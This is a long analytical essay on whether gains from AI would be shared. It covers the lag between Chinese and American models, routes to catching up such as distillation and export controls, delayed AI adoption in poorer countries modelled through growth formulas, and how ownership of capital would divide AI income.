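The estimates also show different trends. By yaroslavvb's measure, the gap for open-weight models fell from about 10 months in December 2024 to 2–3.5 months in June 2026. UK AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's data show China falling further behind, while Artificial Analysis's data show a steady gap. The article suggests that CAISI has a political agenda, but CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

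By late November, the gap between the United States and China looked larger again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports index scores of 65 for the United States and 47 for China, and warns that China's lag could reach nine months.

Artificial Analysis changed its tests after July, so the 3 points from that month can't be compared directly with the current 18. Claude Fable 5's score fell from about 65 points in June to 50 in September under a revised version of the index. The version introduced in October relies mostly on private data, on which open models tend to do worse.

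SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* offers an explanation for the conflicting trends. It divides the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each period, one company makes an advance and jumps ahead, then its rivals work out what it did and close the gap. A study will therefore show a widening gap if it ends just after an advance and a shrinking one if it ends a few months later. This fits the finding in *How far behind are open models* that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its answer to OpenAI's first reasoning model. The pattern also means that we can't learn much about the long-run trend from a year or two of data.

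### How followers catch up

Followers benefit somewhat from waiting, because AI gets cheaper to build. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that this is only part of the explanation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a seventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. CAISI found the two models about equally capable. General progress of 2.5-fold a year would have roughly halved the computing power needed in the eight months between them. If the estimate and CAISI's finding are right, the remaining three- to fourfold reduction must have come from somewhere else, such as DeepSeek's own discoveries or what it learned from rivals.

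Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a company with a tenth of a rival's computing power might compensate, for example by making better discoveries. DeepSeek invented several techniques that save computing power, and a company short of chips has more reason to look for such techniques. But testing a new idea usually takes a lot of chips, and companies with more chips can also pay researchers more. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of chips, developed most of the biggest innovations, including reasoning models.

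A follower can also reproduce what others have discovered. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built their own reasoning models within months of the o1 announcement, as Davidson's point about it would predict.

The leaders benefit from copying too. They read the academic literature and can study every open-weight model their followers release. Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but they don't move mainly to the followers. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions. Some who went back to China hold important jobs, including chief executive of Moonshot.

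Distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival model's answers to a huge number of questions, helps followers more than leaders. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) this way, while about 4 billion were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to other models. Epoch guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

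In a paper quoted in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028*, Anthropic goes further and attributes China's position largely to distillation and loopholes in American chip controls. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would gain from stricter rules, so its view deserves some caution. But the missing factor of three or four for DeepSeek V4 Pro is about what Epoch AI's estimate for distillation would predict.

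Companies behind the leaders can buy some of what they need to catch up. The later stages of training, in which a model practises particular tasks, use a rapidly growing share of the leading companies' computing power. These stages require specialised data and practice environments, which Chinese companies still buy, according to Qian. The House committee found that American firms supply some of the data.

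Stealing the model itself would be faster than any of these routes. A thief would catch up with the leader as soon as the copy was running, but only until the leader finished its next model. To keep up after that, the thief would need to steal again or have enough chips and knowledge to train a successor.

All the other routes take time. Even a company that understood a rival's advance on the day of release would still have to train a new model, which Epoch AI estimates would take perhaps three months, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

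### Chips, money and export controls

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The American companies that build the largest data centres have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, though these figures exclude Chinese state spending.

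China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian argues that this electricity helps China run less efficient chips but can't make up for its lack of advanced chips and memory.

American export controls are meant to preserve that shortage. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Chinese companies have got around the controls by smuggling chips and renting them abroad. Ahmed reports that the rules on renting are now tighter and that American companies have strengthened their defences against distillation.

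For these reasons, Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. It is less certain about later years, because China may learn to make better chips itself.

Chinese developers do better on usage than on spending. The House committee found that their open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. A Mozilla executive quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than the best ones for routine work.

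Open-weight models spread the gains from AI among users, because a company that runs a free model on its own computers keeps most of the benefit. They earn their developers less than closed models with the same number of users would, which leaves less money for chips. The House committee describes the low prices as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says China has begun to make money from that dependence.

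China may also limit what others can learn from it. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas but still let foreigners use them through websites and apps, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

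These rules will change little if Chinese companies keep publishing their models. But if Beijing refuses licences for the strongest ones, users elsewhere will depend more on American suppliers, and American developers will have less to copy. If both countries kept their best methods at home, they would be closer to the isolated economies in the growth models, where a lead is more likely to widen.

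### Models that the public can't use

Public rankings compare only models that companies have released. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to the article, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

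OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

The companies also restrict some of the models they do announce. Claude Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse and distillation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. In tests, that model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox.

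Suppose a leader's internal model is six months ahead of its public one, and a Chinese rival's public model is seven months behind the leader's public one. If the rival releases its models immediately, it is 13 months behind the leader's internal model. If it also holds its best work back for six months, the true gap is still seven months. Nobody outside the companies knows which example is closer to reality, but competition for users gives a follower a strong reason to release early.

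A leading developer that keeps a model internal blocks several of the ways rivals catch up. Rivals can't train on the model's outputs, and they may not even know what it can do. The developer can meanwhile use the model for its own research, but it gives up revenue that could have paid for chips.

A leader might also choose to use up its lead by slowing down out of caution, which would leave the gap smaller than one would expect from differences in chips and talent. Qian quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China, since a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Qian doubts that Americans would ever consider their lead large enough to slow down, because no one she asked could say how large it needed to be.

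### Whether a lead of months would matter

At today's growth rates, these leads fit a distributed takeoff, because an economy that grows 3% a year grows less than 2% in seven months. Customers who wait can get nearly the same AI at a much lower price, and Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. No company has kept a major advance to itself for long since language models became commercially important.

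On the other reading, all of this is true now but unlikely to last. Today's leads arose while people did most of the research. If AI makes progress much faster, seven months could contain more improvement than the previous several years, and the leader might use those months to secure its position. Followers' main ways of catching up would also work less well, since they couldn't distil an unreleased model and a shortage of chips would let them run fewer AI researchers.

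Training time limits both the leader and its followers. If progress became ten times as fast, a follower that needed three months to train a copy of the leader's model would fall behind by as much progress as used to take 30 months. But the leader has to train its models too, so progress could become that fast only if training took less time or mattered less. Either change would help the follower as well, provided it had enough chips.

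How the gap in months changes as progress speeds up would distinguish between the two readings. Suppose a follower is seven months and about 8 index points behind when the frontier starts to advance twice as fast. If copying also becomes twice as fast, the gap stays at 8 points but shrinks to three and a half months, which would support a distributed takeoff. If copying doesn't speed up, the gap stays at seven months but grows to 16 points, and even a short lead would become more dangerous as progress accelerated.

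METR's estimate that progress roughly doubled after October 2025 provides an early test, and the results are mixed. Epoch AI's gap for open-weight models grew from about 7 points to 8 and from three months to four, so the gap in points didn't double and the gap in months didn't halve. On yaroslavvb's measure, the gap in months fell by much more than half, though much of the fall may have come before October 2025. Unlike METR's estimate, neither measure covers unreleased models. A better test would follow Chinese and American models, including unreleased ones, on the same private benchmarks for several years.

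## Whether poorer countries would keep up

Most countries have no AI company near the frontier. Even if the race between American and Chinese developers were close, countries like Nigeria and Bolivia would still have to adopt AI built elsewhere and use it well. The obvious precedent, the Industrial Revolution, is discouraging.

### Late arrival and light use

Average income per person in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, according to *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017). Some countries fell much further behind. Based on estimates for West Africa as a whole, Mali's GDP per person was roughly a fifth of Britain's in 1800. It is about a twenty-fifth today.

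Comin and Mestieri tracked the spread of 25 technologies, from mechanical spindles to the internet, across 139 countries. They distinguished between getting a technology late and using it less than expected for a country's income once it arrives. They call the extent of use "intensity".

The table shows what their fitted trends imply for a technology invented in 1820 and for one invented in 1983, the date they give for the internet.

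| | Invented in 1820 | Invented in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Years from invention to arrival, Western countries | 37 | 11 |
| Years from invention to arrival, other countries | 79 | 14 |
| Intensity of use in other countries, relative to Western ones | 55% | 24% |

The extra time non-Western countries took to adopt new technologies shrank from about 42 years to 3, while the gap in how intensively countries used them grew. Individual technologies vary a lot around these trends, especially in intensity of use. In Comin and Mestieri's growth model, these trends widen the income gap between Western and other countries by a factor of 2.9, about three quarters of the actual increase. Late adoption explains much of the divergence in the 19th century, and less intensive use explains the divergence in the 20th.

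They don't try to explain why poorer countries used new technologies less. Possible reasons include bad roads, scarce credit and politically powerful groups that blocked competitors. If these were the reasons, getting AI to poorer countries sooner wouldn't be enough for them to keep up, because the same obstacles would limit what people could do with it.

More recent technologies give some grounds for optimism. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The gap in intensity has begun to narrow for some newer ones, including 3G, 4G and wind power. But a WIPO report chapter based on this work, also titled *How do new technologies diffuse?*, cautions that this may be partly because these technologies are cheap and easy to scale. Electric vehicles,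 which need charging stations and a strong grid, have taken longer to spread between countries than other recent inventions.

AI could follow either pattern. A chatbot runs on phones and networks that people already have, while an automated factory needs machines, reliable electricity and someone to repair it.

### Countries that caught up

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China show that a poor country can catch up within a few generations. They could adopt existing technologies, and low wages helped them export manufactured goods and invest the earnings in more factories. Leicht adds in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries early on but planned from the start to compete in world markets. Japan and South Korea also had favourable demographics.

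Catching up requires growing faster than the leader for a long time. If a country starts with a tenth of the leader's income and grows 8% a year while the leader grows 2%, it needs about 40 years to catch up. Few countries manage this. From 2016 to 2024, income per person grew about 5.3% a year in China and 1.9% in the United States, but it fell by 0.3% a year in sub-Saharan Africa, according to World Bank figures that Latham-Proença cites.

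If AI raised the leader's growth to 18% a year, the follower would have to grow about 25% a year to catch up in the same 40 years. It might also be unable to start in the usual way, by attracting factories with low wages. Low wages attract factories only while they need workers, so a country that hasn't industrialised before robots become cheap may have little to offer manufacturers.

### Hanson's view of past transitions

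Hanson expects a more even result. His 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity* describes history as long periods of steady growth separated by perhaps four abrupt accelerations, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. In another post, *Flexible Law Wins*, he notes that the economy's doubling time fell by a factor of more than 150 when farming began, and again when industry began. He thought the economy might double every week to every month after the next transition.

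Early adopters gained in each transition, but Hanson argues that their advantage shrank each time. One reason is that people got better at sharing information. A useful gene spreads only through descendants, who displace everyone else, whereas people in other countries can copy a steam engine.

Economies also came to depend on one another over larger areas. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much compared with the rest of Western Europe, because the whole region industrialised together. Hanson also notes that fewer generations fit into each doubling of the economy, so a group with a temporary lead had less time to outbreed its rivals. He admits that this trend depends on generation times. AI could easily reverse it, since a program can copy itself in minutes.

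This is more reassuring for rival AI companies than for poor countries. Hanson says that Western Europe gained more substantially compared with outsiders, and that gain is part of the divergence Comin and Mestieri measured. Mali's prospects depend on whether it would be inside the interdependent region this time. Trade is much more global than in 1800, so it might be, but an automated economy might need less of what Mali sells.

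The trend also comes from only four transitions, and Hanson doesn't measure how unequal any of them was. One reader objected that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret, while a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. Companies do this with the best models, but anyone can download open-weight ones.

### A model of delayed automation

Latham-Proença built a model for the funder Coefficient Giving to estimate how much a delay in adopting AI would cost developing countries. It treats the economy as a long list of necessary tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. If machines do a share $f$ of the tasks and people do the rest, output is

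$$Y = \left(\frac{K}{f}\right)^{f}\left(\frac{AL}{1-f}\right)^{1-f}$$

where $K$ is the stock of machines, $L$ the number of workers and $A$ their productivity. When $f$ is small, extra machines add little for lack of workers, a limit that disappears as $f$ approaches 1.

A firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Machine costs fall steadily, so firms automate the easiest tasks first and the hardest last. If most tasks are of medium difficulty, the share of tasks automated follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

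Poorer countries follow the same path of automation later, because their wages are lower. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It is worth buying in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. If the robot's cost halves every three years, it becomes worth buying in Lilongwe after about 14 years.

Wages alone can overstate the delay, because a worker in a poorer country may also get less done in a day. Other costs work in the opposite direction. Firms in poorer countries often pay higher interest rates, struggle to get dollars for imports, and lack reliable power or engineers. The model combines all of this into one number, $R$, which says how many times less favourable the cost of machines relative to labour is in the poorer country. The delay is then

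$$D = h\log_2 R$$

where $h$ is the time that machine costs take to halve. With a tenfold disadvantage and a halving time of three years, the delay is $3 \times \log_2 10$, or about ten years.

Latham-Proença also checked the ten-year figure against Comin and Mestieri's data. The internet reached slow adopters about six years later than fast ones, and mobile phones reached them about eight years later. He added a few years because poorer countries use technologies less intensively after adopting them.

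In the central case, automation takes 15 years in the leading economies and eventually covers every task. Their growth rises from 2% to 18% a year, but it is only 7.7% when machines do half of the tasks that people do now.

A country that adopts AI ten years late ends up with about a fifth of the income it would have had without the delay. The gap reaches its full size after 25 years, when automation is complete with or without the delay. By the lag formula, the country misses ten years of an extra 16 percentage points of growth a year, which lowers its income by a factor of $e^{1.6} \approx 4.95$.

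This compares the same country with and without the delay, so it doesn't mean anyone gets poorer. In the central case, the delayed country's income still grows about fivefold in 25 years, from $4,200 a person to roughly $22,000. Without the delay, it would have grown about 26-fold. The delayed country becomes much richer but falls much further behind the leading economies, where income grows about 23-fold.

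### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The figure of a fifth is sensitive to each main input. The table shows how it changes when one input varies and the others stay at their central values.

| Change from the central case | Final income as a share of the no-delay level |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Delay of 5 years | 45% |
| Delay of 20 years | 4% |
| Machines take over only 75% of the remaining human tasks | 36% |
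| Machines take over only 50% of the remaining human tasks | 57% |
| Growth of 10% under full automation | 45% |
| Growth of 30% under full automation | 6% |

No strong evidence supports any of these inputs. The 18% comes from a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines produce half their own value each year and people invest 56% of output. Latham-Proença calls it a benchmark, not a forecast. Many economists expect AI to add much less than one percentage point to annual growth. If they are right, a ten-year delay would cost less than 10% of income.

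A faster takeoff doesn't necessarily widen the gap. If machine costs halved every year and a half, the leaders would automate in half the time, but the delay would also drop from ten years to five. As long as full automation still meant 18% growth, the delayed country would end up with 45% of the income it would have had without a delay, instead of 20%. In the model, copying speeds up along with invention only if falling machine costs determine the delay. If a country is waiting for power stations or better courts, cheaper robots won't shorten the wait much.

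The assumption that every country will eventually automate as much as the leaders may be too optimistic. More than a century after electricity came into use, some people still don't have it. If automation in a poorer country stopped at 75% of the remaining tasks, its growth boost would be about six percentage points smaller than the leaders', and the income gap would keep doubling about every 12 years.

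AI could also shorten the delay by supplying skills that poorer countries lack. A Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough engineers might get by with fewer if an AI could guide its staff. And if automation were enormously profitable, investors would have a much stronger reason to bring it to poor countries than they had with tractors or telephones. Latham-Proença accepts that the incentive would be stronger but notes that it wouldn't help where countries lack dollars, electricity or machines. Robot makers might also sell to high-wage countries first, because firms there would pay more.

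The pessimistic result depends on AI being able to do physical work as well as computer work. If robots stayed bad at physical work, rich countries would automate their offices but still need people to make clothes, build houses and grow food. Countries with many young workers could then specialise in physical goods and sell them at good prices.

After the 25 years, the gap persists permanently if growth in every country stays at its new rate, closes if the boost fades, and widens ever faster if growth keeps accelerating. A poorer country could also start to outgrow the leaders, but Latham-Proença thinks this would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy, rather than from machines, whose owners expect payment.

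### Who uses AI now

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates how many working-age people used generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images) in early 2026. It counts users in anonymised data from Microsoft's own products and adjusts for differences between countries in devices and internet access.

| | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
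|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |

The gap in use between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but use has grown almost as fast proportionally in the South as in the North. If the South follows the same S-curve a few years later, the percentage-point gap can widen early on even if the lag in years doesn't grow. These numbers therefore can't show whether poorer countries are falling further behind in years. They are also uncertain for some places, since Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes limited coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China.

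Income explains much of the difference in AI use, but not all of it. Microsoft's earlier *AI Diffusion Report* found that the gap grows sharply in countries with a GDP per person below $20,000. Nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing needed to use AI. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages that AI handles poorly, have fewer users than expected given their income and internet access.

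An International Monetary Fund analysis that Latham-Proença cites also found that use of language models lags substantially in poorer countries. It relied on data from Windows devices, so it may miss people who use AI only on their phones.

Some middle-income countries are doing better. WIPO reports that India, Brazil, Indonesia, the Philippines and Mexico use generative AI far more than expected for their GDP. According to IT-Online, AI use in South Africa reached 23.1% in early 2026, closer to the average for the Global North than for the Global South.

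Generative AI has spread faster than the telephone did. The United States' share of the world's traffic to generative AI services fell from more than 70% at their launch in late 2022 to about 25% a month later.

A country can have many chatbot users without having adopted AI widely in production. Microsoft's measure counts a student who asks for help with an essay and an engineer who hands most of her work to AI as one user each. The United Arab Emirates ranks first at 70.1% and the United States only 21st at 31.3%, but the Emirates probably doesn't get more than twice as much economic benefit per person.

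The benefit also depends on what there is to automate. Much of the American economy is office work, such as banking, law and software, which AI can already do in part. Farming and mining make up a larger share of Mali's economy. A chatbot can advise a farmer about a crop disease but can't harvest the crop. For poorer countries, data on the number of robots, the cost of electricity and how firms use AI would be more informative than the number of chatbot users, but such data are much harder to find.

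### Countries with nothing the leaders need

Leicht worries more about how much say countries without frontier AI would have than about how rich they would be. He accepts that their people would probably live well by today's standards, but he argues that these countries could end up on a "permanent periphery", with too little economic or military weight to influence the countries that build AI.

American workers who lose out to AI can at least vote for a government that taxes and regulates the companies responsible, but people in the 193 countries that Leicht counts as having no frontier developer cannot. Even if they had no access to the best systems, they would face AI-assisted criminals and foreign competitors with lower costs.

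Leicht thinks access is already becoming less certain. When Anthropic began a limited release of Claude Mythos 5 in April 2026, the first list of approved users included no firms or governments outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to add more users, the US government objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power. A later executive order gave the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to frontier models before their public release. The government also used export controls to effectively cut off global access to Claude Fable 5.

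Leicht fears that a two-month lag could quickly compound. But if the lag stayed fixed and output grew 18% a year, as in Latham-Proença's central case, a country's economy would be only about 3% smaller than it would otherwise be. A nine-month lag, at the upper end of recent estimates for Chinese models, would make it about 13% smaller, while a ten-year delay in automation would make it 80% smaller. For most poor countries, access to the very best model therefore matters much less than power, credit and machinery.

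Leicht's argument is stronger where AI systems compete directly. A bank whose defences would have stopped every attack a year ago is still vulnerable if attackers now have better AI. The same problem arises in financial trading and with weapons. A short lag would also leave a country much further behind if growth became much faster than 18%.

### What trade and cheap models could do

Companies that are two or nine months behind can still sell useful AI, and competition between them has kept prices low. Open-weight models also give poorer countries a fallback that no foreign government can take away, although it would get worse with time if developers stopped publishing new ones. Leicht thinks Chinese companies are starting to withhold theirs, and he expects those companies to have trouble keeping up as computing costs rise.

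Countries that adopt AI slowly can still import cheaper goods made with it. They can also earn more from exports if growth in the leading countries raises demand for things those countries can't easily make. Minerals are the most likely candidate, and Brazil has plenty that robot and battery makers need. Tourism might grow too. Clothing and other simple manufactured goods look less promising, since automated factories could make them near the customers.

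Cheap imports raise living standards but give a country no bargaining power. To gain that, it has to sell something the leading countries would struggle to replace. The Netherlands has chipmaking machines, South Korea has advanced memory and Taiwan has chip factories. Leicht suggests that India could build on its drug manufacturing, and Germany, Italy and Japan on their skill with physical production. Other countries could host American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the AI they run. He thinks the United States would find it hard to break such a deal because it would lose computing power it had already paid for.

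He warns against the opposite strategy of keeping foreign AI out to protect domestic developers. Firms that had to use worse AI would fall behind their competitors abroad and then need protection themselves. South Korea could shelter its industries for a while because it was growing faster than the rest of the world, so it was closer to the frontier when it opened up. A country that shut itself off during an AI takeoff would probably end up further from the frontier.

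Leicht's advice is mainly for rich countries that lack frontier AI, and he says poorer ones have fewer options. A country with frequent power cuts can't offer much to a company that wants to build a data centre. A mining country has something to sell, but if several others sell the same ore, its buyers can go elsewhere. The country would be in a stronger position if American and Chinese companies were competing for the ore than if one of them had pulled far ahead.

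## How the gains would be divided among people

Even if many projects share in the growth from AI, most people might get little of the income. For example, a country of 1,000 people might have a total income of $100 million a year, with $40 million from wages and $60 million from AI profits. Everyone earns the same wage.

Spreading growth across more AI projects doesn't necessarily spread it among more people. Suppose the profit comes from ten equal AI firms, each with a single owner. The ten owners are 1% of the population and receive about 60% of all income, or just over $6 million each. Everyone else gets $40,000. If there is instead only one AI firm and all 1,000 people own equal shares in it, everyone gets $100,000.

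Competition between the ten firms would reduce the owners' share but still leave it large. If it lowered prices enough to cut profits in half, and everyone benefited equally from the lower prices, the ten owners would get about 31% of the total instead of 60%.

### Wages as machines take over tasks

All income goes either to workers (the labour share) or to owners of property such as machines, buildings and companies (the capital share). *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts the capital share in rich countries at between 20% and 40% historically. Because machines have needed workers, accumulating machines has lowered what each one earns and raised wages, which has kept the capital share from continuing to grow. That would change if machines could work without people.

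Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what would happen to wages along the way. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. Labour remains scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $\Phi$ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, this holds until machines can do 91% of tasks. In one of their examples, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines reach 91%. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that automation will keep being good for workers.

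Investment can prevent the fall in wages by increasing $K$, so wages depend on how fast investment proceeds relative to automation. If some tasks always remain for people, and machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining ones each year, the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations imply the following long-run wage growth.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Wage growth per year |
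|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | Wages collapse and then stagnate |

At 15%, output grows 18% a year and wages grow 6%, so workers get richer while their share of income shrinks towards zero.

If machines eventually do everything, wages collapse no matter how much people invest. In the simulations, wages rise slightly before collapsing if full automation takes 20 years, and collapse after about three years if it takes five. In both cases, they end up at a little over a third of their starting level. In another scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around year 9, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

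None of these results depends on the number of AI projects. Ten competing firms that automated 20% of the remaining tasks each year would be worse for wages than a monopoly that automated 9%.

However, full automation might not lower wages. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek find that the effect on wages depends on how closely machines can replace people and whether natural resources limit growth. The table shows their long-run results when technological progress improves only machines.

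| Machines as a replacement for people | Natural resources | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close but imperfect | No limit | Falls to zero | Rise rapidly |
| Perfect | No limit | Falls to zero | Stall |
| Close but imperfect | Some limit | Falls to zero | Rise or fall |
| Perfect | Some limit | Falls to zero | Fall towards zero |

Wages can rise in the first case because people would still be relatively better at some tasks, and an enormous stock of machines would make people's work more valuable. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants with different skills, who may lower some workers' wages but raise existing workers' total earnings.

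In the third case, wages rise only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is low enough. About 5% of income goes to natural resources today. If that share stayed the same, the elasticity would have to be below 20, so wages could rise even if machines were very close substitutes for people.

Robots could also hurt workers by drawing investment away from the equipment that makes them productive. In Trammell and Korinek's model of this effect, when equipment earns a third of the income in industries that still employ people, wages rise only if technology in those industries improves more than half as fast as robots do.

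All four cases end with a labour share of zero. Wages might be high enough for people to live well, but almost all income would go to owners.

### Who owns the capital

Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of the public shares held by households in 2023. The next 9% owned 39%, and the poorest half owned 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for share ownership. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, and AI would do little to make homes more productive.

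If all income came from capital and households owned capital in the same proportions as they own public shares today, the average household in the top 1% would receive 2,700 times as much as the average household in the bottom half. The poorer household would get 2% of average income, so output per household would have to grow 50-fold before that household received as much as the average household does now.

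Ownership of AI start-ups is probably even more concentrated, though Trammell and Patel give no figure. Founders, early employees and large investors own most of a start-up while it is private. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Ordinary savers indirectly own some of this capital through shares in public companies that have stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI.

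### Whether inheritance would decide who is rich

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow across generations unless something like a war or heavy taxation interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages, but will probably be right once machines no longer need workers.

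Faster growth would make differences in saving lead to larger gaps in wealth. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and one reinvests 90% of its income while the other reinvests 80%. At a 5% return, the first family is 1.3 times as rich as the second after 50 years. At a 50% return, it is 5.8 times as rich.

Today, people often make new fortunes by starting companies. If AI did the work of entrepreneurs, people could no longer get rich this way, and family wealth would depend mostly on how much parents had and how much they passed on. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to whichever of the richest people at the transition, or their heirs, saved the most and invested for the long run.

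The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that a labour share of zero is an extreme case, and that capital's share could rise to 70% or 80% and then stop. Unless machines can replace people perfectly, capital's share can approach 100% only if investment remains worthwhile however much capital there already is. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes machines obsolete sooner. If equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, new machines must always earn 33% a year.

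Returns might easily exceed that threshold at first. Binder's estimate that a fully automated economy could double in about a year already allows for replacing worn-out machines, though not for obsolescence. It is much less certain that returns would stay that high. But even if Albrecht's objection is right, income could still be very unequal. If capital's share of income stopped at 80% and people owned capital as unequally as they own stocks, the top 1% would receive 43% of all income through their capital alone.

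Albrecht also disputes Trammell and Patel's main remedy, a global and highly progressive tax on capital. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax, investments taxed at 50% have to earn 8% before tax. People then build fewer machines, and workers who use machines earn less. International coordination can stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they can still respond to the tax by saving less.

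This is a serious objection while wages are still a large part of income. It is weaker after full automation, when most people would have little wage income to lose. Until then, a government could use the tax revenue to compensate workers. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth but think it would still be worthwhile.

The economist Tom Holden replies that inequality in consumption matters more than inequality in wealth, so governments should tax consumption. A billionaire who lives modestly and reinvests the rest would pay little under such a tax. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, paid back equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving. But they object that it would let ownership, and the political power that comes with it, become ever more concentrated. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Holden's reply and other responses to the essay in *Dos Capital*.

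Mowshowitz sees little reason to assume, as the debate does, that people would still own most of the capital or that property rights would survive if AI outperformed people at everything. If people did remain in control, he thinks a very small tax would make everyone rich by today's standards, and he wouldn't mind if others owned galaxies.

### Taxing one firm or many

The number of AI firms affects how a government could redistribute the gains. Economists distinguish the normal return on capital, which is the minimum investors need to invest, from rents, which are any profits above it. *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a summary of a paper by two economists, gives their central rule as taxing rents heavily and leaving the normal return untaxed.

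Suppose a monopoly makes $100 billion in profit and needs only $10 billion to justify its investment. A 90% tax on the remaining $90 billion raises $81 billion without making the investment unprofitable. If ten firms compete until their combined profit is only the $10 billion needed to justify their investment, the same tax raises nothing. Their customers benefit through lower prices instead, but how much each customer gains depends on how much they buy, so people with no income, who can't buy anything, gain nothing.

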